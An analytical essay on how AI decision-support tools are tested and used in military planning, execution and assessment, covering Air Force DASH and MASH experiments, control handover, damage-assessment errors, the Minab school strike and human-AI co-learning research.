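DefenseScoop, which watched part of the event, reported that when a task appeared in the operators' system, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with an explanation. Operators tried it in 45-minute simulations, sometimes with the developers sitting beside them. This setup helps developers improve the software quickly, but it is a poor test of how the software would perform for crews working without them.

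### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In September 2025, DASH 3 turned to complete courses of action. Six companies and a military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy vessel.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that AI systems generated plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

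Henley doesn't define "viable". Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, take it to mean essentially that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. On that reading, viability is closest to feasibility, the first of NATO's tests for a course of action. A viable plan could still lose too many lives or be a poor way to achieve the commander's aim. Henley also doesn't report how many plans the percentages are based on, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

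The 97% also comes from one company's program, the best of several, while the 48% describes the human planners generally, so the comparison favours the software. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), that company had put all the numbers into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material for its program. A headquarters would have to do the same with data that arrive during a battle, some of them late or wrong.

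The test was hard on the human planners. Most knew air operations but not the naval, space and electronic problems they faced, and one had only two years' training. They had about 20 pages of new material to read and an hour for the problems, under deliberate pressure. The software received the same briefing and could recall all of it. The planners also couldn't use classified networks, so they worked with unclassified imitations of the systems they knew.

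These conditions make 48% a poor estimate of how trained planners perform on their normal work, though the result is still informative because real crews will meet unfamiliar problems under stress. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which makes the software's performance more impressive but provides little evidence of how well it would work over months.

Weather, which had exposed the infrared mistake in DASH 2, was still only partly tested because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). He also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

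The operators' conclusions seem more modest than the headlines. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more, but described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" that people could build on. This is compatible with 97% viability, because a plan can be possible and still need a good deal of work.

### The 2026 experiments

The Air Force next linked the three functions in a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, in May 2026. In each simulation, one company's program proposed actions, another's matched capabilities to those actions, and a third's built courses of action. Air Force software passed data between the three programs. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Space Force members took part for the first time and that analysis of the data was still under way.

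Linking the programs is a more realistic test, because a wrong answer from the first can now spoil the results of the other two. But Henley's most specific result is one captain's estimate that his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. By then the team had also had a week's practice. Henley adds that operators submitted more and better courses of action in the second week, when the developers had improved the software and the operators knew it better.

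In another DASH, held in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs and runs with the companies' software, and quotes the lead scientist's conclusion that a well-designed team can free up operators' attention. The account includes no figures for speed, accuracy or workload, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. Ohlund said that future experiments would use more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That would be an advance, though it will be harder to judge whether a plan is "viable" when experts disagree about what a good plan looks like.

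### Whose performance the studies measure

A planning experiment can measure the software, the people, or the two working together. Reports on these experiments often switch among the three within a paragraph.

| Trial | What the main result describes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | Software's plans, with and without two fixed instructions | Other programs and one expert who controlled units throughout |
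| DASH 1 | Crews with software for speed, mainly software for the number of solutions | Crews without software |
| DASH 2 | Mainly software's recommendations | Crews without software |
| DASH 3 | Software's plans | Human planners' plans |
| MASH | One crew with software, by its captain's estimate | The same crew a week earlier |

DASH 3 has "human-machine teaming" in its name, but its headline result compares humans against machines. Nguyen's remark suggests that operators did edit the software's plans. The Air Force could learn a lot by publishing how those edited plans scored. Editing could raise the score, but it could also lower it, as when the officer in the two-road example checked a very reliable program.

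Some studies of language-model assistants evaluate only the assistants' answers. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) tested an assistant that answers questions from a chapter of a fighter tactics manual. Three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated three models' answers to five questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Two models averaged 4.67 and the third 4.00 on the question about the advantage of flying as a pair instead of alone. With three raters, those averages are totals of 14 and 12 points, so one pilot's taste could account for the whole difference. The ratings also don't measure whether the answers help pilots fly or plan better.

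This research most needs controlled experiments that compare officers planning with and without AI. No published study seems to have randomly assigned trained staff officers to plan with or without a current AI system and then had independent judges score the plans they chose. The closest is the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which used West Point cadets, who are not yet officers. Planning also differs from the cadets' task. A planner comparing three river crossings, for example, has more time than the cadets did to question the AI's advice, and has no single correct answer to find.

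Such an experiment wouldn't be especially difficult, since the Air Force already has the operators, simulations and software for it. Each staff could work on several problems of similar difficulty in random order, using AI for half of them. Judges who didn't know how each plan was made could score it, and a human opponent could then play against it. The software's unedited plans should go through the same process. Researchers could also plant an error, such as outdated information about a bridge, to see whether the staff finds it.

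### Whether faster options lead to better decisions

Speed clearly helps when a workable plan now is worth more than a better plan later. Aircraft low on fuel with a damaged home base can't wait 19 minutes, and neither can a convoy that reaches a flooded ford with the enemy nearby.

In slower planning, generating options may take only a small share of the time. If each of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the process by only about 7%. Software could speed up other steps too, but some depend on the outside world. The convoy's staff might receive ten routes in seconds and still have to wait an hour for a scout to measure the river.

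Having more plans to choose from helps only if the staff can recognise the good ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that the quality of plans is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A staff that picks at random would average 50 however many plans it had. A staff that always picks the best would average 75 with three plans, 91 with ten and 99.7 with 300, so most of the benefit comes from the first few plans.

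The programs in DASH 2 that produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems averaged 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, reading the solutions to one problem would take two and a half hours. If 70% were valid, as with one company's tool, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. In its request for proposals for DASH 3, available on the contract-listing site BidNet Direct, the Air Force said it expected more courses of action than people could analyse by hand, and suggested showing them as a network of connected paths.

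Planning software has to rank the options it finds, and the plan with the highest score is often one it has overrated. If the software ignores cloud, for instance, it will overrate plans that rely on infrared weapons. The more options it searches, the more likely it is to find one that benefits from something its designers forgot. A commander could guard against this by asking for three or four plans that differ in their main assumptions, rather than those with the highest scores.

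People may also learn from the slow method. A crew that spends 19 minutes building a plan finds out which tanker aircraft are scarce and why the obvious route won't work, which is useful when the plan starts to fail. A crew that receives the plan in a minute could spend the other 18 testing it against different enemy moves, and might then understand it better than if they had written it. Or the crew's superiors could give it more tasks, as the captain's five or six tasks an hour suggest. The published DASH results don't show which of these leads to better decisions.

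### Systems that armed forces already use

The Pentagon is already contracting for language models in command and control, although questions about their use remain open. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists US contracts that include Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open model that Scale AI adapted for jobs such as generating courses of action, and Thunderforge, a 2025 project to help commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe with wargaming and planning.

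The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out several steps without a person prompting each one, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. They turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project, which builds on technology from the companies Palantir and Lumbra. The Pentagon says that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

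That assurance covers the final decision, but the agents still determine which developments reach the commander and which options appear on the screen. Being able to reject a bad option doesn't let a commander choose one that the agents never offered. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing during development and fielding but gave no results at the launch. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

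More ordinary staff work has also changed quickly. In 2025, a senior Pentagon official said that under 2% of the department's workforce of three million used AI in their jobs. By the summer of 2026, its general-purpose platform, GenAI.mil, had reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). Someone who has used the platform once may not use it regularly, and most of the work done on it is probably not battle planning. But its spread means that many staff officers will have a language model available when they write an estimate, whether or not their headquarters has adopted a planning system.

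Evidence from combat is more limited. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) attributes the claim in the title to Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who was describing an operation that year. Conley was well placed to see how crews used the tool, but counting the aircraft it saved would require knowing what the crews would have done without it.

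### Smaller staffs and the people who check the plans

If software can do much of a staff's work, armed forces will want smaller staffs. Richards and Arrington make a good case for them, because a small headquarters is easier to disperse and hide and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. They would cut the parts that produce information, such as those that keep estimates up to date, and largely keep the people who coordinate it and are responsible for it. They also warn that a small staff may struggle if it loses its network connection or a section chief in a crisis.

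Producing estimates and checking them are harder to separate than this suggests, because an officer who has kept fuel estimates for years knows when a number looks wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's worry about commanders' judgement applies here too, since officers who start out with the software may never get that practice. A headquarters would lose this skill slowly and look more efficient in the meantime. Armed forces could have junior officers produce some estimates by hand and compare them with the software's, though this would use up some of the staff time the software saves.

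Discussing DASH 2, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he naturally thinks of reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, but that a space sensor might be better because it puts no aircraft at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software is most useful to him when it suggests something he wouldn't have considered, but he is also least able to check those suggestions.

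A naval or space specialist could check the AI system's output, but a smaller staff is likely not to have one. A second AI system might catch some errors if it uses different data and doesn't have the same weaknesses as the first. Otherwise the headquarters needs a specialist it can reach quickly, even when the enemy is jamming its communications.

Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed for AI-enabled staffs. The trial would be most informative if exercise controllers made it difficult, for example by cutting the network, removing the intelligence chief halfway through, and planting an error in the plan, such as the use of an infrared weapon on a cloudy morning.

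## Sharing authority during a mission and assessing its results

Once a commander has chosen a plan, the people and machines carrying it out have to handle events it doesn't cover. Under adjustable autonomy, the authority given to an AI system rises or falls during a mission. An uncrewed vehicle at the head of the relief convoy might steer itself along the track and need approval to leave it, but be free to find another route if it loses radio contact.

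With adjustable autonomy, the vehicle can move between steps on the ten-level automation scale instead of staying at the one a designer picked for the task. It could move from level five, where it waits for approval, to level seven, where it acts and then reports, and later move back. Designers therefore also have to decide who may change the level, on what evidence, and how everyone else finds out.

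Authority can also change slowly, between missions. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's soldiers watch AI agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. For now, a human stays in the loop for all the work. The board can review weeks of results before deciding, while a convoy commander may have to decide within seconds from one blurred image.

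### Who changes the machine's authority, and on what signal

| What triggers the change | Example at the flooded ford | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The convoy commander tells the vehicles to look for another crossing | A busy commander may not get round to it |
| The AI system | The software takes over routing because the operator seems overloaded | The software may misjudge the operator |
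| A preset rule | The vehicles turn back after five minutes without radio contact | The planners may not have foreseen the situation |

Researchers often call automation "adaptable" if the person changes how authority is shared and "adaptive" if the system does. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, which its pilots came to trust, follows a preset rule to take the controls and give them back.

The usual signals for transferring control are the person's workload, the system's confidence and the state of the mission. Software can estimate workload from slow replies, missed events or heart rate. Suppose it takes over routing whenever its estimate passes 70 out of 100. If the estimate hovers around 70, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. Designers can avoid this by setting two thresholds, for example so that the software takes over at 80 and hands control back only below 50.

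Signals such as the operator's workload and the machine's confidence can conflict. An ambush overloads the operator, which is a reason to give the machine more authority, but it also puts the machine in an unfamiliar situation, where its confidence and authority should fall. Planners therefore need to agree in advance on a default, such as stopping or holding course, though a vehicle that stops during an ambush may block the road for everyone behind it. A later section describes one model that sets authority with an equation.

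### What goes wrong at handover

A person who takes over from a machine gets control at once but does not immediately understand what has been happening. For example, an operator who has spent twenty minutes on other work may not know that the vehicle has already tried two crossings, or why it rejected them.

Rebuilding that understanding takes time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, timed 26 drivers resuming control in a simulator when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds when the drivers had been doing another task, and the slowest took over 20 seconds. An uncrewed wingman flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in six seconds and 5 kilometres in twenty. Pilots are better trained than drivers, but the drivers had only one vehicle to think about. An operator can also have control of a vehicle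 before knowing what to do with it. If designers plan around the median, half of all takeovers will take longer than they expected.

Handing control back to a human may not be possible. Agbeyibor and colleagues (2024) studied reconnaissance with autonomous pilots. If the machine flies while the person aboard runs the search, and that person has never learned to fly, they can't take over. The person can still have authority over where the aircraft goes and when it leaves, but the aircraft has to be able to land itself.

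The third common failure is confusion about who is doing what. An operator may believe that the software is still watching the riverbank after it has handed that job back. Pilots guard against this by having one say "you have control" and the other confirm it aloud. A machine can require a similar confirmation, but it also needs a rule for what to do if none comes.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that commanders and states remain legally responsible for military operations whether or not they use AI, but that it may be much harder to work out who was at fault when bad data, a wrong output and an operator's mistake all contributed. Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), holds that developers are also responsible for the actions of the systems they create.

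Madison and colleagues describe a stricter standard called meaningful human control. A person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not meet this standard. An operator who takes over from the system two seconds before a weapon is released has formal authority but probably not meaningful control.

### Crews with autonomous aircraft and ground robots

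*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) reports one of the clearest experiments on adjustable autonomy. In a simulated reconnaissance mission, participants identified targets in a drone's imagery, planned routes for a ground robot, handled messages and watched for changes on a crowded display. They worked without help, with target-recognition software that was always on, or with the same software switched on only when they began to miss too many changes.

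Both kinds of help improved people's awareness of the situation and reduced their workload. People noticed changes best and reported the lowest workload when the help came only as needed, which is decent evidence that the timing of automation matters as well as the amount. However, the researchers used how well people noticed changes both to trigger the help and to judge its success. A system that steps in whenever one score drops will tend to improve that score, and may do less for anything it doesn't track.

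In *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming* (2011), de Visser and Parasuraman tied automated help to the amount of work people had to do. People reported more trust, more self-confidence and less workload than they did with constant help or none. In a companion experiment in which the recognition software made mistakes, people and software together did better than either alone.

Differences in the tasks may explain why these results differ from those of the US Army simulations, in which people micromanaged their drone swarms and lost to units under AI control. In the reconnaissance experiments, the software did one tedious job and left the person in charge of the rest, while the swarm operators were competing with a machine at coordinating many vehicles quickly. Handing over a whole task may work better than sharing it when the task is too fast for a person to follow.

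Tests in real aircraft have produced much less evidence about handover. In tests of AI-flown dogfights that DARPA described in 2024, a modified F-16 made 21 flights with safety pilots aboard who could switch the AI off. They never needed to do so during the dogfights. This was an impressive result for the AI, but it meant the dogfights provided no evidence about how well pilots take over.

Uncrewed wingmen have developed quickly since then, and by mid-July 2026 the US Air Force had completed its first live-fire test of one, Anduril's YFQ-44A. A live-fire test can't show how many such aircraft one pilot can direct. Sampson (2026), in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, reports that the manufacturer BAE Systems expects fighter pilots to also direct swarms of drones and has built a prototype helmet display to help them.

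Robotics researchers have a simple estimate for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long each check or instruction takes. If a drone can go 100 seconds alone and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person could handle six drones. A pilot who spends half the time flying could handle only three. Even three is optimistic, because this calculation assumes the drones need attention one after another, and a missile launch would make them all need it at once.

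A good trial of uncrewed wingmen would therefore have the same pilots fly with two, four and six of them, with authority fixed in some flights and adjustable in others, and include failures at unexpected times. It should report how long the pilots took to understand each failure, not just how long they took to touch the controls. No published trial of the new aircraft seems to have done this.

### Damage, objectives and teamwork

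After the mission, the staff assesses three things. The first is battle damage, an estimate of what an attack did to its target. Under US doctrine, this assessment starts with physical damage (is there a hole in the radar dish?), then covers function (does the radar still work?) and finally the larger system (can the enemy's air defences still track aircraft?). Second, the staff must judge whether the operation is achieving its objective, which it may not be even if every strike succeeds. The third is how the team worked. Members discuss this in an after-action review, where they compare what they planned with what happened, ask why, and decide what to change.

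AI is most naturally suited to assessing physical damage, because software can compare images from before and after a strike and combine them with other evidence, such as whether a radar has stopped transmitting. But a silent radar may still work, since its operator may have switched it off to protect it. Accuracy also varies with conditions. Just Security reports that in early tests of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, the software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. Those figures are too old to describe current software, but a staff would still need to know how well its damage-assessment tool performs in snow, smoke or rubble.

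An AI system that tracks progress towards an objective depends on someone's definition of success. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British legal advisers consider whether forces *could* lawfully strike a target, while policy advisers consider whether they *should*. A lawful strike can still make local people stop cooperating with an army, but a program that scored the campaign by targets destroyed would record the strike as progress.

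An AI system can help reconstruct the mission for an after-action review, and it can also be reviewed as a member of the team. Reviews help human teams. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average over control groups.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the Army's after-action review and asked people who knew strategy games to look for faults in a game-playing AI. Those who followed the structured review were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as those who did not. The AI was simpler than a modern language model and the setting was a game, but the experiment does test whether this kind of review helps people find an AI's mistakes.

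When a team includes a language model, reviewers need a log of the model's inputs and outputs, what people saw and when they acted. Asking the model afterwards why it recommended a route is a poor substitute because its explanation may be inaccurate.

### How an assessment error reaches the next plan

Suppose a force attacks 100 radars and destroys 70. Its damage-assessment software correctly identifies 90% of the destroyed radars but also labels 20% of the working ones as destroyed. It will report 69 radars destroyed (63 correctly and 6 wrongly) and 31 still working, of which 7 are actually destroyed. Planners who rely on this report may send aircraft past the six working radars labelled as destroyed and attack the seven destroyed ones again.

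The reported total is almost right, so a commander who checks only the overall success rate would see no problem. If the enemy then started using decoys and only 40 attacks succeeded, the software would report 48 successes (36 real and 12 false), and a quarter of the radars it labelled as destroyed would still work. A planning program that learned from those labels would overrate the weapon just as it became less effective, and assign too few weapons to each target.

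Assessment errors can last longer than planning errors because a false report of success removes the reason to look again. With a planning error such as a bad route, the convoy's crew finds the mistake when they reach a river they can't cross. The best protection is to check a random sample of the reported successes, as well as the doubtful cases, against evidence from a source that played no part in planning the attack, such as a later flight or a person on the ground.

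### How much research covers assessment

Assessment has received much less attention than planning and execution, though no published review appears to have counted studies by phase. The US Air Force's DASH and MASH experiments all tested steps that come before an attack. COA-GPT and the experiments on choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles also dealt with planning. The squad robot, the Minecraft rescue missions, the aircraft-identification task and the adaptive help for drone operators dealt with execution. The experiment by Khanna and colleagues is a rare example of research on assessment, but its participants were reviewing a game.

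Policy research also tends to give assessment less attention. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) looks for military uses of AI decision support other than targeting, where it is already used. One of its two case studies is the cycle that US forces use to plan daily air operations. The cycle ends with assessment, but the paper works through developing targets, choosing weapons, allocating aircraft and issuing orders without giving assessment its own section. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* finds that AI's place in the Army's "decide, detect, deliver, assess" targeting method is underdeveloped in operational doctrine.

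This doesn't measure the size of the gap. Classified work on damage assessment could be extensive, and civilian researchers have done much work on recognising damaged buildings after disasters. But neither would answer the missing question in research on teams, which is whether a staff with an AI system judges its own results better.

Part of the reason is probably practical. An experimenter can time a plan in minutes and ask judges to score it the same day. Checking an assessment requires finding out what really happened, which may take weeks or be impossible in enemy territory. Simulations could help, because the experimenter knows which simulated radars still work.

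### The Minab school strike and the 2026 hearing

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It reportedly killed between 150 and 175 people, including more than 100 children. By September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

The head of US Central Command confirmed that US forces used a variety of advanced AI tools in the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said publicly that Maven combined intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated courses of action. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that xAI's Grok contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets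 within 96 hours". None of this evidence establishes what the software did with the school.

Accounts of that strike rest largely on unnamed officials. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed it to people working with outdated information. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) relays the review's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline mentions only AI, but the article lists overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

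The two accounts are compatible, since relying too much on software is a human error. There is no public evidence that Maven or a language model picked the school as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role.

The most detailed allegation is that nobody checked whether the target information was out of date. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting, says the school site had once been a military facility, but images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible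 for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

If the officials are right, the staff missed a problem that the system did not report, which is the less-studied form of automation bias. It was also a handover failure, because the staff believed the software was checking the age of the intelligence and the company believed the staff were doing it. More accurate recommendations from Maven would not have fixed this, since nobody was responsible for the check.

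On 16 September, three days before the reporting on the Pentagon review, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a better guide to concerns about military AI than to what happened in Minab. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

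The pace of the campaign makes that concern reasonable. Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which works out to about one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target. But staffs may have checked many of the targets before the war began, so these averages can't show how long anyone spent on a particular one.

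As one proposed remedy, a House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This might have made no difference in Minab, because the old record of a military site was also a non-AI source and would have matched the target. The analyst's note from 2019 would have exposed the mistake. A useful verification rule would therefore focus less on whether AI produced the second source than on how recent it is and whether it is independent of the first.

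The strike is also a failure of assessment. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible, yet lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon may have privately corrected its databases and procedures by then. If it hadn't, staffs planning later strikes could have made the same assumption about what Maven was checking.

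## Co-learning and the argument that military teams need it

When a staff finds out what Maven doesn't check, the system learns nothing about the staff in return. Some researchers want military AI systems to learn together with the people who use them, which they call co-learning.

Van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) define co-learning as a process in which people and AI systems that work together "adapt to each other and learn together over time". Each partner learns about the task, itself, the other partner and how to divide the work. In *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, van Zoelen adds that the partners can eventually consolidate, share and sustain the adaptations that work. On this stricter reading, both partners have to change in response to each other and be able to reuse those adaptations.

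### Three cases that fall short

Suppose a convoy crew spends months with a ground vehicle whose software never changes. The crew notices that the vehicle stops whenever dust covers its left camera, so they put it at the front of the column. This is ordinary learning about a system, and a training course could have taught the crew the same thing.

In another unit, operators keep correcting a program that labels farm trucks as military vehicles. Engineers retrain the program on the corrections overnight, and the next morning it makes fewer of these mistakes. The program has learned from the operators, but they may not know what changed. They might keep checking every farm truck and miss a new kind of error. For this to be co-learning, the operators would also have to learn from the program's changes and adjust what they check.

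The hardest case is an operator who works for weeks with a scout drone that learns by trial and error. The operator starts slowing down before blind bends, and the drone learns to fly ahead when that happens. Neither can describe this routine, because the operator follows it without thinking and the drone stores it only as numbers.

Van Zoelen calls this process co-adaptation, and the routine a collaboration pattern. Co-adaptation lasts, unlike momentary adaptation, such as a soldier and a robot each making way for the other at a door. But a replacement operator wouldn't know the routine, and the drone might fly off when the operator slows down for a pothole. Co-adaptation is half of co-learning in van Zoelen's account. The other half begins when one partner recognises the pattern and tells the other, for example when the operator names it "check the bend" and tells the drone when to do it.

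Under the looser 2025 definition, the operator and the drone could already count as co-learning. Van Zoelen's definition is more useful to armed forces because crews rotate and a commander can't approve or forbid a routine that nobody can describe.

### Emergent and intentional learning

The operator and the drone learned their routine without anyone planning it, which van den Bosch and colleagues call emergent learning. In their example, one team member sees another struggling and stops to help, and the other learns that it can count on help with that task. Intentional learning happens in situations designed to produce it. For example, if a team member fails because it lacks some knowledge, its partners might ask it to explain what it did, which would expose the gap.

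Learning design patterns are one way to support co-learning. Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch (2021), in *A study into Human AI Co-Learning*, used a pattern in which a person writes a new rule for a robot and the robot explains how the rule will change its behaviour. This gives the person a chance to catch a bad rule. For example, a robot told to avoid water might reply that it will now refuse to cross any ford, including the one on the convoy's route.

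*A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar prompts for people who run electricity, railway and air traffic networks. The AI system might ask an operator which signs led them to expect a certain outcome, then compare the prediction with what happened. Hamouche and colleagues argue that people learn only by accident, if at all, from a system that just recommends solutions, and that using it may erode their skills. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the prompts.

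Van den Bosch and colleagues also distinguish adapting from learning. A team may get past an obstacle without having all the relevant information, but it has to reflect afterwards to learn why the solution worked. For example, if a vehicle will not enter a ford, its crew might take over and drive it across. They then have to compare the vehicle's depth readings with the real depth to tell whether it was too cautious or they were lucky. Without that comparison, they may just learn to override the vehicle.

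Emergent learning takes no extra time, but nobody checks what the partners have learned. A unit may not have time for intentional learning during a mission. The after-action review is an obvious place for it because armies already hold these reviews.

### The six challenges

*Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019) sets out what the members of a human-AI team would need in order to learn together. It uses a hypothetical search for victims in a mountain valley that may contain toxic gas. A team leader directs one group with a drone and another with a ground robot, and software assistants help both the people and the machines work as team members. The examples below come from that scenario or extend it.

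1. **A shared vocabulary.** The drone's software may have learned to tell passable ground from impassable ground without having a word for either. It needs to report "blocked" in a sense that the leader and the ground robot share.
2. **Shared work agreements.** The drone group is inexperienced, so it agrees to send the leader regular overview pictures. The team also needs a way to change that agreement as the group improves.
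3. **A model of the task.** After getting stuck on wet ground, the robot should connect rain, its choice of route and the result, and choose differently next time.
4. **A model of oneself.** The drone has to know how long its battery will last, and its operator has to know that she tends to get absorbed in one job.
5. **A model of others.** The operator's assistant notices that she is fixed on a stream of data and draws her attention to the battery and an approaching storm.
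6. **The ability to communicate and explain experience.** At the debriefing, the assistant explains why it thought she was stuck. The leader refines the explanation, and the assistant keeps the improved version.

Language models have made the first and last of these much easier because they can discuss a mission in ordinary words. But a model that discusses a lesson fluently may still not apply it on the next mission unless something stores the lesson and retrieves it at the right moment.

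Researchers also disagree about how much a machine must know about its partner. In a proposition published with the thesis, van Zoelen claims that an AI system can adapt properly to a person without a formal model of them. That seems right for the drone at the bend, which only has to respond to a change of speed, but less plausible for the assistant, which has to work out what the operator has failed to notice.

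### The military case for co-learning

In October 2020, the US Army's Armaments Center and the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university group affiliated with the Defense Department, held a workshop on AI and systems engineering for more than 200 people. The workshop report, SERC's *Research Workshop* (2020), describes "Human-Machine Co-learning" as the expected long-term outcome of three waves of work. Engineers would first make AI decisions easier to understand, then build learning systems that remain robust and predictable, and finally build systems that learn dynamically from their surroundings.

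*AI4SE and SE4AI* (Pepe and Hutchison, 2022) describes how a series of these workshops drew on hundreds of people from government, industry and universities, and helped direct SERC's research towards co-learning. The workshops have continued every year up to 2026, according to SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Research Application Workshop*.

The workshops show that Army engineers and their partners want co-learning, but not that soldiers need it. Maathuis and Cools (2025) give more of a reason in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, arguing that people and AI systems must keep learning from each other to stay safe and effective in rapidly changing conditions. They also criticize current work for often studying how a single agent learns instead of the exchange between agents.

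The argument that military teams need co-learning seems to rest on four premises: conditions change in ways that neither the human nor the AI was prepared for; their models of each other go out of date; learning by only one of them can't fix this; and the two can learn together safely while the system is in service.

### Whether conditions change too much for prior training

An enemy benefits from making training out of date. If software recognises trucks by their outline, the enemy can change the outline with netting or a metal frame. To reflect this, Maathuis and Cools assume in their simulation model, which a later section describes, that the AI system's competence decays as its surroundings become more volatile. They did not measure this decay.

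But even if conditions change, the team in the field may not be the right place to learn about it. One crew might see the new frames on five trucks, while a developer who collects reports from the whole force might see them on five hundred and could send every unit a better program. General-purpose models may also cope with the frames without any update. And some conditions hardly change, such as the danger of flying into a mountain, which the F-16's collision-avoidance system doesn't need to learn about from its pilot.

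A central update can still arrive too late, and it won't include local facts, such as which farmer's trucks use the northern road on market days. The argument for co-learning is therefore strongest for tasks that involve an adaptive enemy or require local knowledge, but it gives little reason to make every military system learn.

### Whether partners' models of each other go out of date

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*, start from the fact that people differ in their knowledge, abilities, preferences and strategies. These can change over a long collaboration, so what an AI system learned about its partner in the first week may be wrong by the tenth. Team members also develop conventions through their shared history, which a new operator lacks. For example, they might specialise in certain roles after finding out who is good at what.

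This explains why a machine's model of a person goes out of date. A crew's understanding of a machine, however, goes out of date largely because of software updates. If the software never changes, the crew has more time to understand the machine. A system that keeps learning may therefore cause the problem that co-learning is supposed to solve.

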